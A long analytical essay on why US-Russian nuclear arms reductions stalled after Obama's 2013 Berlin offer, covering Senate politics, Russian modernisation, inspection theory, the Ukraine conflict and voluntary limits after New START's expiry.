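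Congress could also refuse to pay for cuts. In its defence bill for 2014, the House tried to ban spending on retiring missiles, submarines or bombers if that would take the American force below New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers, unless a new treaty was in force. The final act contained only a statement that Congress wanted further reductions to come by treaty. Two years earlier, the House had passed conditions that could have stopped Obama from carrying out New START itself, but House and Senate negotiators removed those too. No law therefore prevented Obama from moving several hundred warheads into storage, but he could expect a budget fight if he tried.

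Republicans had been more relaxed about procedure when Republican presidents made cuts. Brookings' *Presidents, nuclear reductions and the Senate* points out that George H. W. Bush eliminated thousands of tactical weapons in 1991 and 1992 and appears not to have consulted Congress. From 1997, Congress barred Clinton from retiring 50 large ICBMs and four missile submarines early. It repealed the ban for George W. Bush, who wanted to make the same reductions. Many senators sincerely thought 1,000 warheads were too few, but their insistence on a treaty looks more like a way to stop Obama than a settled view of the Constitution.

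### Missile bases and allies

Ten Republicans from states with ICBM bases issued statements against the Berlin proposal. One, Mike Enzi of Wyoming, accused Obama of trying to "appease" Russia. The bases bring jobs, and their senators had reason to worry that a smaller force would eventually mean fewer jobs. But the proposal did not require closing any bases. Under a ceiling of 1,000 warheads, 400 ICBMs with one warhead each would have left room for about 600 warheads on submarines and bombers.

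The Republican committee also argued that American nuclear weapons reassure allies, though it named no ally that had objected to the cut. The need to reassure allies had not always prevented cuts before. The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations kept nuclear cruise missiles for submarines partly for the sake of allies in Asia, but Obama decided to retire the ageing missiles and reassure those allies with other weapons.

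The Pentagon concluded in 2012 that the United States and its allies would be secure with 1,000 to 1,100 deployed warheads even if Russia kept 1,550, according to The National Interest's *Strategic Stability*. Obama could therefore have made cuts without bargaining with Moscow.

### "What we have is relatively new"

Three months before the Berlin speech, Sergei Ivanov, Putin's chief of staff and a former defence minister, told a Moscow newspaper why Russia was not interested in further reductions. He said Russia had finished developing a new generation of missiles and submarines, which would last 30 or 40 years. When Americans proposed more cuts, he wanted to answer, "excuse me, but what we have is relatively new". Interfax's *Russia today is not interested in U.S.-proposed arms reduction* reports that he also agreed with his interviewer that cuts were easier for the Americans, who had more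 weapons to spare.

The programme he described dates from the late 1990s. The Russian analyst Pavel Podvig traces it in *Russia’s Current Nuclear Modernization and Arms Control* (2018). Russia began deploying a single-warhead ICBM, the Topol-M, in 1997. Some restrictions on multiple-warhead missiles ended when START expired in 2009, and the next year Russia began deploying the Yars, a version of the Topol-M with several warheads. It also started work on the Sarmat, a much heavier missile that can carry about eight to ten warheads.

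Podvig expected Russia to end up with roughly 350 ICBMs, 192 submarine missiles and 60 bombers, carrying about 1,400 warheads under New START's counting rules. Ivanov exaggerated if he meant that Russia would have to scrap new missiles to reach 1,000 warheads. With one warhead on each missile and bomber, the force would count as only about 600 warheads, so Russia could have kept every missile and removed warheads, as the United States did with its ICBMs. But there is little point in building a heavy missile to carry one or two warheads. Podvig thought that in most cases Russia would have had to scale down programmes already under way.

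Those programmes had powerful supporters. Podvig argues that Russia's leaders wanted rough equality with the United States and the ability to retaliate, and that targeting plans never determined how many warheads they sought. Those goals were loose enough to justify almost any weapon. Missile design companies proposed projects, and the government tended to choose the ones that kept factories and design bureaus working. The Defence Ministry could reject projects, and in 2017 the government dropped a planned rail-mobile missile for lack of money. On this account, a one-third cut would have troubled Russian industry more than Russian strategists.

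Some prominent Russians wanted deeper cuts. In January 2013 Igor Ivanov, a former foreign minister who had left government, called for meeting New START's limits early and opening talks on further reductions, according to Interfax. But Andrey Pavlov and Anastasia Malygina of Saint Petersburg State University recall that after New START most people in Russia thought further reductions very unlikely. In *Russian Perspective* (2020), they call the treaty "quite convenient for Russia" because it left Moscow free to develop new weapons and choose its own mix of forces.

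### Parity, money and upload capacity

An equal ceiling of 1,000 would have preserved parity, so Russia's desire for parity by itself only weakly explains its resistance to deeper cuts. In a better version of the argument, Sinovets (2013) says Russian planners expected old missiles to wear out faster than factories could replace them, leaving Russia with one missile for every three American ones from 2020 to 2028. Agreeing to cuts would only draw attention to Russia's weaker conventional forces, while building more ICBMs would protect what Sinovets calls the last attribute of its superpower status.

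Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, drew the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. In *Hitting the Re-START Button*, Kimball (2013) argued that Russia would struggle to keep up with the United States unless both countries made cuts. Russia was already below New START's ceilings and was spending heavily on new missiles, so a lower ceiling would have let it keep parity with fewer new missiles. According to a Brookings article, the Berlin cuts would have saved the United States $2 billion to $3 billion a year.

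The gap that Sinovets described never opened. In its last declaration, in 2022, Russia had 540 deployed missiles and bombers, compared with 659 for the United States. Russia managed to pay for parity, which makes its refusal in 2013 look less reckless than Kimball suggested. It could still have had parity for less money, but the companies lobbying for the new missiles would have lost that revenue.

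Kimball also argued that when the two countries signed New START, the United States could potentially have doubled its deployed warheads by loading stored warheads onto its missiles and bombers, and Russia could not have matched it. Esin (2019) cited this American reserve as Russia's reason for wanting to extend the treaty. A lower ceiling on warheads alone would have added to the reserve, so Russia needed a lower ceiling on missiles and bombers too.

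Russia could have proposed such a ceiling without having to cut its own forces. In March 2013 it had 492 deployed missiles and bombers, while the United States had 792 and was due to come down to 700. A limit of 600 would have required the United States to cut another hundred, and would roughly have fitted the force that Podvig later expected Russia to build. The House was trying that year to forbid this kind of reduction, so Obama might not have been able to accept. But a Russian government that wanted cuts and worried about upload capacity had good reason to propose the limit, and Russia made no counteroffer.

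Instead, Russia narrowed the gap by building missiles with room for extra warheads. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, the Russian research group PIR Center had estimated by 2020 that the United States could deploy 3,570 strategic warheads and Russia 3,205 if New START ended.

In *Restoring Russian-U.S. Arms Control*, Podvig (2024) doubts that numerical balance ever mattered much. He notes that Moscow accepted significant disparities in START II and the Moscow Treaty, as well as the American upload advantage in New START. He thinks Moscow valued the agreements more for confirming its standing as Washington's equal. This gave Russia a reason to keep negotiating with the United States, but New START already provided that status.

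### Were inspections the obstacle?

Two American political scientists, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, have a more general explanation for why countries rarely limit their weapons. Fear of secret cheating is not enough, they argue, because a country can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. The trouble is what else the inspectors might see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set this out in a model where one country might arm and another watches it. The first country has no reason to cheat if:

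δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the two countries' combined gain from a deal. G is what the cheat gains from having the new weapons rather than being punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight a country gives to the next round's payoffs. The left side is the largest reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

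Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 30, k is 0.5 and δ is close to 1. Monitoring must then detect at least 17 percent of attempts. If G doubles to 60, the minimum rises to 50 percent, because more tempting violations require closer monitoring.

But closer inspection may also reveal where a country's weapons are and how to destroy them. If the inspecting country would learn enough to gain more by attacking or building up than by keeping the deal, the other country will not let its inspectors in. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough to deter cheating and still safe for the country being inspected.

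Coe and Vaynman find this problem in arms talks between the world wars. Governments limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but Britain resisted inspections on land because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. In the INF talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled for much narrower access, and the Americans devised a sensor that identified banned missiles leaving a factory without exposing the secrets of the permitted ones.

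The theory does not explain why Russia refused Obama's offer. By 2013 each country was allowing up to 18 inspections a year, and these could have checked a limit of 1,000 deployed warheads in the same way. Cheating would have been slightly more tempting at the lower level, but a couple of hundred hidden warheads would still have made little difference. Russia had told the Bush administration in 2008 that Russian law allowed inspections only under a binding agreement, but even an informal agreement could have relied on New START's inspections while the treaty lasted.

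The theory is more useful for the broader treaty that Washington wanted next. The Congressional Research Service says the two countries never limited stored warheads partly because of the risks of intrusive monitoring. Podvig suggests moving bomber and nonstrategic weapons to central storage to avoid some of this problem. Inspectors could then confirm that the ordinary bases were empty of weapons without seeing a warhead, although the number in storage would remain unlimited.

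Coe and Vaynman also think domestic opposition to arms control arises because governments refuse inspections strict enough to satisfy their rivals' hawks. This explanation does not fit the Senate of 2013 well. Some Republicans did doubt that Russia was keeping its promises, but stricter inspections would not have answered their complaints about nuclear spending, Russia's tactical weapons or the Senate's right to vote.

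### How to recognise a pretext

Two of Coe and Vaynman's cases show how easily outsiders can misjudge a government's motives. When Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, senior American officials concluded that he was hiding something. Captured recordings of his meetings show that he and his aides feared inspections would endanger the regime, which the United States was trying to overthrow. The Soviet armed forces, by contrast, resisted inspections in the 1980s citing security, but memoirs and Politburo accounts show that the political leadership came to think the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

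Historians do not yet have comparable records of Kremlin discussions in 2013. Sergei Ivanov's interview is the closest thing to an admission, since he gave a reason for refusing cuts that was unrelated to American behaviour. It is weaker evidence than a private record would be, because he was also boasting about Russian weapons to a popular newspaper.

If these disputes were Moscow's real reason for resisting deeper cuts, it should have responded when Washington removed a grievance, but it offered nothing in return for the cancelled fourth phase. It should also have treated similar weapons alike. An article in Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, points out that New START did not limit long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea, and asks why conventional ones should upset the balance if those do not. Moscow could answer that an attacker is more likely to use conventional missiles, but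 not that they are more destructive. The article found no serious military obstacle to a limit of 1,000 warheads.

Russia spent heavily on weapons meant to defeat missile defences, which suggests that the fear was real, but Podvig's history of the Avangard glider makes this less certain. Soviet designers began the project in 1987, and Russia shelved it after the Soviet Union collapsed. The design bureau revived it after the United States left the ABM Treaty and won support with a demonstration flight in 2004. Missile defence was clearly a persuasive argument in Moscow, whether or not the people making it were worried. Podvig believes that Russia's leaders later decided their new weapons were an adequate answer to American defences. If those defences had been the obstacle to deeper cuts, Russia should then have become more willing to accept a lower ceiling, but it did not propose one.

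Russia may also have been holding back cuts as a bargaining chip. Pavlov and Malygina write that Russia could not match American technology and wanted to draw Washington into talks about weapons outside New START. From 2011 to 2016, Russian officials repeatedly said they might leave the treaty over missile defence. They stopped once the Trump administration seemed likely to abandon it first, because Russia wanted to keep the treaty. Russia's objections could still have been sincere under this explanation, which is hard to rule out because Washington never offered binding limits on its defences. But to trade warheads for such limits, Russian officials would have had to say how many they were willing to give up, and in 2013 they named no number.

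## How did the conflict over Ukraine stop arms control talks?

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, nine months after Obama made his offer in Berlin. The two governments were already making no progress on deeper cuts, and the conflict over Ukraine gave each of them new reasons not to try again. After launching its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russia stopped most of the cooperation that New START still required.

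### Linkage and compartmentalisation

A government practises linkage when it ties progress on one issue to concessions or conduct on another. Compartmentalisation, the opposite, means keeping talks on one issue going regardless of other disputes.

American and Soviet leaders sometimes continued arms control despite other conflicts and sometimes let those conflicts interrupt it. In May 1972, two weeks before a summit in Moscow, President Richard Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using to supply the country. The Soviet leaders received him anyway, and the two sides signed the ABM Treaty and the first SALT agreement. In January 1980, days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a further treaty on missiles and bombers. The Senate never voted on it, partly because of the invasion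 and partly because the treaty was already short of votes.

The usual argument for keeping arms control separate from other disputes is that rivals most need limits when they are closest to fighting. Linking arms control to those disputes appeals to governments that do not want to do normal business with an aggressor, or that think the other side wants an agreement badly enough to make concessions for it.

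In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, Sullivan (2023) called compartmentalisation, or keeping arms control separate from other disputes, the "bedrock" of nuclear security for decades. His early example was the 1963 test ban, which Washington and Moscow agreed nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. This history is incomplete because it omits Carter's 1980 request that the Senate delay SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Biden administration had also broken off nuclear talks with Russia 15 months before Sullivan spoke.

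### What Crimea changed

On 1 April 2014 NATO's foreign ministers suspended "all practical civilian and military cooperation" with Russia. Under their statement (NATO, 2014), ambassadors and more senior officials could still meet, mainly to discuss the crisis. The Pentagon also stopped discussing missile defence with Moscow, the one subject on which Russia had said what would satisfy it.

New START also seemed to be in danger for a few weeks. The Moscow Times reported that an unnamed source told Russian news agencies in March that Moscow might halt inspections because Washington had suspended military cooperation. But in May Ryabkov said Russia had no reason to stop carrying out the treaty, according to *Russia Says START Deal With U.S. Still On Despite Ukraine Crisis* (The Moscow Times, 2014).

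Russia continued to comply with New START during the first year of the conflict over Ukraine. Between February 2014 and February 2015, each country carried out all 18 inspections the treaty allowed, as it had in the three previous years, according to Brookings. By the end of January 2015, the two sides had exchanged 7,877 notifications since the treaty began, and they were still exchanging data on their forces every six months. That February, the Russian ambassador in Washington, Sergey Kislyak, said he did not foresee anything that would force Russia to reconsider its commitment (Arms Control Association's *Top Russian Official Backs New START*).

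In December 2014 Gottemoeller, by then the State Department's top arms control official, praised Russia's "businesslike attitude" to New START but said the Ukraine crisis had complicated negotiations on new cuts, Space Daily reported. She added that American lawmakers would have to defend making cuts with Russia "at a time of profound crisis".

New START survived the conflict over Ukraine when talks on a new treaty did not, partly because inspectors could carry it out with little publicity and each government learned something useful about the other's forces. A new treaty would have required a US president to negotiate with Putin in public and then win over two-thirds of a Senate that wanted to punish Russia.

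### The missile treaty dispute

In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had violated the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American officials later identified the missile as the 9M729.

The announcement came four months after the annexation of Crimea, but the dispute began before the annexation. According to a New York Times report cited in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Breaches INF Treaty, U.S. Says*, Russia began testing the missile as early as 2008, and Gottemoeller first raised it with Russian officials in May 2013, a month before the Berlin speech. The Congressional Research Service (2014) says the first briefing to Congress was in late 2011.

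Russia denied the charge, complained that Washington had provided no proof, and accused the United States of its own violations. Among other things, Moscow argued that the Mk-41 launchers Washington planned to install in Romania and Poland for missile defence would break the treaty, because the US Navy fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from the same type of launcher at sea. The complaint had some technical basis, since the United States test-fired a cruise missile from an Mk-41 on land in August 2019, weeks after leaving the treaty.

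In 2014 neither government wanted to be the one to end the treaty. Gerasimov told his American counterpart that Russia was committed to it. Stephen Rademaker, a former Bush administration official, advised Congress against withdrawing because he thought Russia wanted to get out and should bear the political consequences alone.

The dispute would have made deeper cuts less likely even if Russia had left Ukraine alone. Any president who asked the Senate to approve a new treaty would have had to explain why Russia would comply with it when American intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that Russia was violating an old one.

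### The plutonium agreement

Russia used linkage most clearly with an agreement signed in 2000, under which Russia and the United States would each dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons-grade plutonium. The total of 68 tonnes would be enough for about 17,000 nuclear weapons, according to *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (Reif, 2016).

Putin suspended the agreement on 3 October 2016. In the President of Russia's *Decree by the President of the Russian Federation* (2016) he blamed "unfriendly actions" by the United States and its failure to meet its obligations on disposal. He also sent parliament a bill listing what Washington would have to do before Russia resumed cooperation, and signed it into law four weeks later. Reports by Reif, TASS, the Jamestown Foundation and Eurasia Review's *Putin Signs Decree Suspending Russia-US Deal On Plutonium Disposal* together give these conditions:

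- repeal of the Magnitsky Act, a 2012 American law that punishes Russians linked to the death in custody of the lawyer Sergei Magnitsky
- repeal of the Ukraine Freedom Support Act of 2014
- an end to all American sanctions on Russia
- compensation for the damage the sanctions had done, and for the damage from the sanctions Russia had imposed in return
- a smaller American military presence in countries that had joined NATO after 2000
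- a clear American plan for disposing of the plutonium irreversibly

Only the disposal plan concerned plutonium, and it reflected a real disagreement. Both countries had agreed to turn their plutonium into reactor fuel. The American fuel plant was far over budget, and the Obama administration wanted to dilute the plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that someone could dig it up and use it in weapons. The US Energy Department replied that recovering it for that purpose would cost far too much.

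The agreement let the two sides change the method if both consented, but they had not yet held formal talks on a change. Moscow could have asked for those talks if plutonium had been its main concern. It is hard to believe anyone there expected the United States to pay for the effects of Russia's own sanctions.

Reuters (2016) saw Russia's suspension of the plutonium disposal agreement as a sign that Putin was willing to use nuclear disarmament as a bargaining chip. Two days later, Russia dropped two smaller nuclear research agreements and said it was retaliating for the sanctions over Ukraine. But Putin was not risking much, since he declared that Russia was not using the plutonium for weapons, and Reif found no sign that Russia would abandon its own disposal plans.

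Russia kept New START, which it valued, separate from the dispute over Ukraine. Over roughly the same period, it was taking warheads off its missiles to meet the treaty's limits, with all the sanctions still in place. It did link the plutonium agreement to Ukraine, but it could do without that agreement, and it withdrew from it altogether in October 2025.

In January 2017, days before he took office, Trump briefly suggested his own link between Ukraine and arms control. He told *The Times* of London and the German newspaper *Bild* that the United States might ease its sanctions on Russia as part of a deal that included large nuclear cuts. He never turned this into a proposal. In his first call with Putin as president, he reportedly called New START a bad deal, and that summer Congress gave itself the power to block sanctions relief. The trade would also have weakened the main American penalty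 for the annexation of Crimea in exchange for nuclear cuts that did nothing for Ukraine.

### The break after February 2022

Biden and Putin agreed in June 2021 to start a "strategic stability dialogue" to prepare for future arms control. By the end of September their officials had decided to set up two working groups, one on the aims of future agreements and one on weapons with strategic effects. The United States suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

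Washington soon reconsidered, and on 1 August 2022 Biden said he was ready to negotiate a replacement for New START, but that this required a partner acting in good faith. A week later Russia barred American inspectors from its nuclear bases. The two countries had been discussing how to restart inspections after the pandemic, but Russia then cancelled a meeting on the subject planned for that November in Cairo, Cordell reported for Reuters. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation of the treaty.

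Moscow's explanation changed over these months. At first it complained that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept Russian inspectors from working freely in the United States, which the State Department denied. By 8 February 2023, Moscow was also objecting to American policy as a whole. The Russian *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) accused Washington of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine and ruled out any concessions on New START, even on meetings of the commission that handled disputes under the treaty, until the United States changed its "hostile policy".

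Putin suspended Russia's participation on 21 February. According to Meduza (2023), he said it was nonsense to admit American inspectors while Washington was helping Ukraine attack Russian aviation. Ukrainian drones had struck Engels, a base for Russia's strategic bombers, the previous December.

In its statement that day, the Russian Foreign Ministry rejected the idea of keeping arms control separate from other disputes. It called arms control "inseparable from the geopolitical, military and strategic reality", argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed since 2010, and accused the United States of a "material breach" of the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, as the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia’s New START Suspension* points out, so Russia needed another legal ground.

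Much of the evidence for this breach had nothing to do with Ukraine. The ministry complained that the United States had stopped counting more than 100 launchers and bombers that it claimed to have converted, without letting Russia properly check the conversions. It also brought up missile defence and the British and French arsenals.

Putin's argument about inspectors fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since Russia was fighting a country that relied on American intelligence. But a count of the warheads on a missile would do little to help someone plan a drone attack on an airfield whose location was well known. The danger from inspectors also does not explain why Russia refused to attend the treaty commission, which could have met in a neutral country.

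In *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), the Polish Institute of International Affairs saw the suspension as an attempt to force Western concessions over Ukraine by threatening an arms race, which it said would cost Russia more than the United States. Russia's own statements partly fit this interpretation. Ryabkov said the suspension would last until Washington abandoned its hostile policy, "primarily concerning the developments in Ukraine", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). However, Russia weakened the threat by promising to stay within the treaty's central limits.

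### An offer without preconditions

Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, responded to the suspension by saying that Washington would discuss strategic arms with Russia "irrespective of anything else going on in the world". On 2 June 2023 Sullivan went further, saying the United States was ready to start work on a framework to follow New START "rather than waiting to resolve all of our bilateral differences". The day before, Washington had stopped sending Russia the routine notifications the treaty required, so that Russia would not keep benefiting from a treaty it was not carrying out. Sullivan called this step reversible.

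The Russian Foreign Ministry was sceptical of Sullivan's remarks at first, but the Kremlin then called them "important and positive", according to the Arms Control Association. On 16 June, Putin again dismissed the idea of talks, particularly on tactical weapons (Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*). No dialogue had begun by September, and in January 2024 Lavrov announced that Russia had rejected the offer. He said he saw no basis for discussing strategic stability while the West waged a "hybrid war" against Russia.

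Each government took the position that suited it in the war. Compartmentalisation, or keeping arms control separate from the war, would have let Washington keep arming Ukraine while reducing the risk of a nuclear confrontation and regaining access to Russian bases. Russia had less reason to reassure the Americans, because fear of nuclear war was probably one of the main things limiting Western help to Ukraine.

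### Did Ukraine cause the stall?

The conflict over Ukraine cannot have caused the original stall, because the Berlin offer failed before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Even after the annexation, the two countries could still agree when both saw an advantage in it. Between then and the full-scale invasion, with fighting in eastern Ukraine for most of that time, they met New START's limits, came close to a freeze on all their warheads, and extended the treaty by five years. But none of these steps lowered the treaty's limits, which suggests that something other than Ukraine was preventing further reductions.

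The conflict prolonged the stall by removing opportunities to end it. It halted the discussions on missile defence in 2014 and the strategic stability dialogue in 2022. Losing the dialogue was probably more serious, because New START had only four years left and a successor would have taken a long time to negotiate.

Without the invasion, the United States and Russia would still have disagreed in the dialogue about missile defence, conventional weapons and Russia's nonstrategic weapons. Biden and Putin might have restored inspections and agreed on a successor with limits close to New START's. A cut to 1,000 deployed warheads looks much less likely, because Russia had shown no more interest in one by 2021 than in 2013.

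Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) argues that progress on Ukraine would make it easier to rebuild the political will for more ambitious agreements. That is plausible, but a peace settlement would at best leave the two countries with the disputes they had before the war.

### The position in late 2026

Since Trump returned to office, the war has been a less convincing explanation for the lack of talks. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year and asked for nothing on Ukraine in return, but Trump let the treaty expire without accepting. *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (Isachenkov, 2026) reports that on the day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021.

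Since then Moscow has given mixed signals about nuclear talks. In June 2026 Ryabkov said that Washington seemed open to discussing some aspects of strategic stability, but productive dialogue would first require noticeable shifts in American policy towards Russia. "There are no such shifts," he said, according to the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. In September Peskov called arms control talks with the United States "long overdue" (The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026)).

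On 20 October, Peskov said that the two countries should resume their dialogue on strategic stability. Just over two hours later, RIA Novosti reported Ryabkov as saying that Russia saw no preconditions for resuming it. According to Vesti, Ryabkov also told reporters that the prospects for energy cooperation with the United States were quite good and that Russia would develop them. Russia is evidently willing to keep energy separate from its disputes with Washington.

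Ryabkov held to this position after the Shenzhen meeting in November, Kommersant reported. In 2016 Russia published a list of what it wanted in return for resuming the plutonium agreement, but it has not said which changes in American policy would now be enough for it to discuss nuclear weapons.

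## Can voluntary limits replace a treaty?

With no negotiations under way, the only limits on American and Russian strategic weapons are those each government chooses to keep. A country can make a unilateral cut, removing weapons whatever its rival does. In a parallel cut, each side announces its own reductions and expects the other to match them. Two countries can also keep observing the limits of a treaty that has expired or that they signed but never ratified. Washington and Moscow have tried several of these arrangements since the 1970s, with mixed results.

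### The initiatives of 1991 and 1992

The largest voluntary cuts began on 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow. The Soviet Union had thousands of short-range nuclear weapons in republics that were about to become independent countries, and President George H. W. Bush wanted Moscow to secure them quickly. A treaty would have been too slow, since START had taken nine years to negotiate.

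Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, more than 2,000 of them. He also ordered tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and took the bombers off alert. Gorbachev replied eight days later with a similar list. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, promised to destroy all of the ground forces' tactical nuclear warheads, half of those for air defence missiles, half of those for tactical aircraft and a third of the navy's. These promises became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

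The United States had removed nonstrategic nuclear weapons from its ships by the middle of 1992 and dismantled its last nuclear artillery shell in 2003. Russia's record is harder to judge because the two sides never agreed to exchange data or allow inspections. Russia later said it had cut its nonstrategic weapons by three-quarters. But outside estimates of the Soviet stockpile of these weapons in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000, so a cut of that size could have left about 3,000 to 5,500.

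In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, then the State Department official in charge of arms control, said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its promises under the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The Russian Foreign Ministry answered that the promises had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed the initiatives among the commitments Russia had broken. The United States complained mainly about Russia's ground forces, which were supposed to have given up all nuclear warheads but now operate Iskander missiles that can carry them.

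Despite these doubts, the initiatives took far more weapons out of service than New START did, and did it sooner. But both governments wanted to get rid of the weapons. American generals had little use for nuclear artillery once the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and Moscow was anxious to get its warheads back from the other republics.

### Observing SALT without a treaty in force

The Interim Agreement of 1972, which froze the number of missile launchers, expired on 3 October 1977, before the two countries had finished SALT II. Shortly before that date, each government separately stated that it would do nothing inconsistent with the old limits.

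Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. Ronald Reagan called the treaty "fatally flawed" when he ran for president. But in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Both countries retired older submarines as new ones arrived. In 1985 Reagan had an American missile submarine dismantled so that its replacement would not take the United States over SALT II's limit of 1,200 missiles with several warheads each.

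President Reagan gave up the policy of observing the SALT II limits in May 1986, citing Soviet violations that included a forbidden new type of ICBM. That November, the US Air Force put its 131st bomber with long-range cruise missiles into service, which took the United States over one of those limits.

For nine years after the Interim Agreement expired in 1977, the two countries kept to most of the SALT limits, but neither reduced its forces to meet a lower limit. SALT II would have required the Soviet Union to cut its missiles and bombers from about 2,500 to 2,250 by the end of 1981, but it did not make that cut because the treaty never took effect. Neither agreement capped the total number of warheads, and the number on Soviet strategic missiles and bombers more than doubled between 1977 and 1986.

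### Proposals for cutting without a treaty

In November 2012 the International Security Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts that advised the State Department, proposed that the United States tell Russia it was prepared to go below New START's limits as a matter of national policy if Russia would do the same. The board, led by former defence secretary William Perry, thought this would be quicker than a treaty and would avoid a difficult ratification. It also hoped a lower American total would give Russia less reason to build a new heavy missile, which became the Sarmat.

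Voluntary cuts would have been easy to verify at first, because New START's regular declarations and inspections would have covered them. The cuts would have taken the place of a new treaty, but verifying them would still have depended on New START, which could last until 2026 at the latest.

Others wanted Obama to cut without waiting for Russia. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called his Berlin speech "somewhat underwhelming", partly because a one-third cut was the least ambitious of the options his administration had discussed the year before. The article also pointed out that the speech and the White House fact sheet of the same day were worded differently. Obama said the United States could maintain deterrence "while reducing" its deployed weapons, which left him room to act alone. The fact sheet had "while safely pursuing" a reduction, which suggested that the cut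 depended on Russia.

The Pentagon had already concluded in 2012 that the United States could safely make such a cut even if Russia did not. The exchange model gives a rough estimate of how many American warheads would survive a Russian first strike. If both countries had 1,000 warheads and hid 30 percent of them, 392 would survive. If Russia kept 1,550 and the United States had 1,000, about 323 would survive, which is 18 percent fewer but still more than the 300 that Cartwright had called "catastrophic". A president who wanted to hit 250 hardened sites after the strike would have too few warheads in either case.

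### Objections to acting without a treaty

Opponents complained that voluntary cuts are easy to reverse, since a later president could put the stored warheads back on their missiles, and so could Russia. But cuts under a treaty like New START would have been just as easy to reverse physically, because New START did not require either side to destroy a warhead. Treaties can also end quickly. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, but George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it on six months' notice. The most durable part of the 1991 initiatives was the American destruction of nuclear artillery shells, because rebuilding them would have taken years and a great deal of money.

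A second objection was that a unilateral cut would give away reductions the United States could have traded. This objection is fair if Russia was willing to trade. In 2013 Obama offered to cut several hundred American warheads in exchange for Russian cuts, and Russia did not say what terms it would accept. A unilateral cut might have left the United States with less to offer later for limits on Russia's nonstrategic weapons, but it could still have bargained with its stored warheads.

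Senators also objected to losing their role in approving arms cuts. The law did not prevent a nonbinding cut, but the next president could have dropped it. Reagan observed SALT II for almost six years after campaigning against it. He had practical reasons to, since the Soviet Union could have added missiles and warheads faster than the United States at the time. A voluntary limit can therefore survive a change of president if the new one also finds it useful. Obama's problem was that the senators he bypassed could have retaliated against his budget or the next treaty he sent them.

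Verification was the weakest objection in 2012, when inspectors were still visiting both countries' bases. It is the most serious one now.

Tim Morrison, who worked on arms control in the first Trump White House, told senators shortly before New START expired that the only reliable way to enforce a treaty is to threaten "a compelling response" to any failure to comply, according to CBS News. This is a reason to keep the ability to add warheads, which voluntary limits would allow, though a country still has to detect a violation before it can respond.

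### Russia's pledge after 2023

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 over American support for Ukraine but promised to keep to the treaty's central limits. Without inspections or Russian data, the United States had to check compliance through national technical means, such as satellites and intercepted signals from missile tests.

In successive reports, the State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits. Its least reassuring assessment, covering 2024, was that Russia had probably stayed near the warhead ceiling for much of the year and might at times have slightly exceeded it.

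The Federation of American Scientists notes that this assessment came from national technical means and cites it as a sign of how capable they can be. The assessment also shows their limits, because satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in 2022, so two more on a single missile would have put it over the treaty limit of 1,550. An inspector who opened that missile could have found the discrepancy.

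An excess that small has no military importance, but it can do political damage. On the day New START expired, Trump wrote that it was "being grossly violated". Russia had violated the provisions on inspections and data, but his own State Department had found at most a minor and temporary breach of the limits on the number of weapons.

### Putin's one-year offer

On 22 September 2025, Putin said Russia was prepared to observe the treaty's central limits for one year after it expired if the United States "acts in a similar spirit", according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The offer included no verification. Isachenkov wrote that Putin presented it as a way to gain time to negotiate a successor and warned that the treaty's end could encourage other countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

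The offer would have required little change from either side, because each had planned its new missiles and submarines assuming that neither would exceed the limits. Russia would not have had to readmit inspectors or remove any weapons. In return for observing the limits, it would have kept the United States from putting stored warheads back on its missiles. The United States would have had the same protection against Russia for a year.

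American analysts disagreed about whether voluntary limits were worth having. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, urged both countries to honour New START's limits while they negotiated, which she thought might take months or even years. She warned that they could otherwise field hundreds more weapons within weeks. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) replied that limits from 2010 were "no longer relevant" because China was expanding its arsenal so fast and Russia had many nuclear systems the treaty did not cover.

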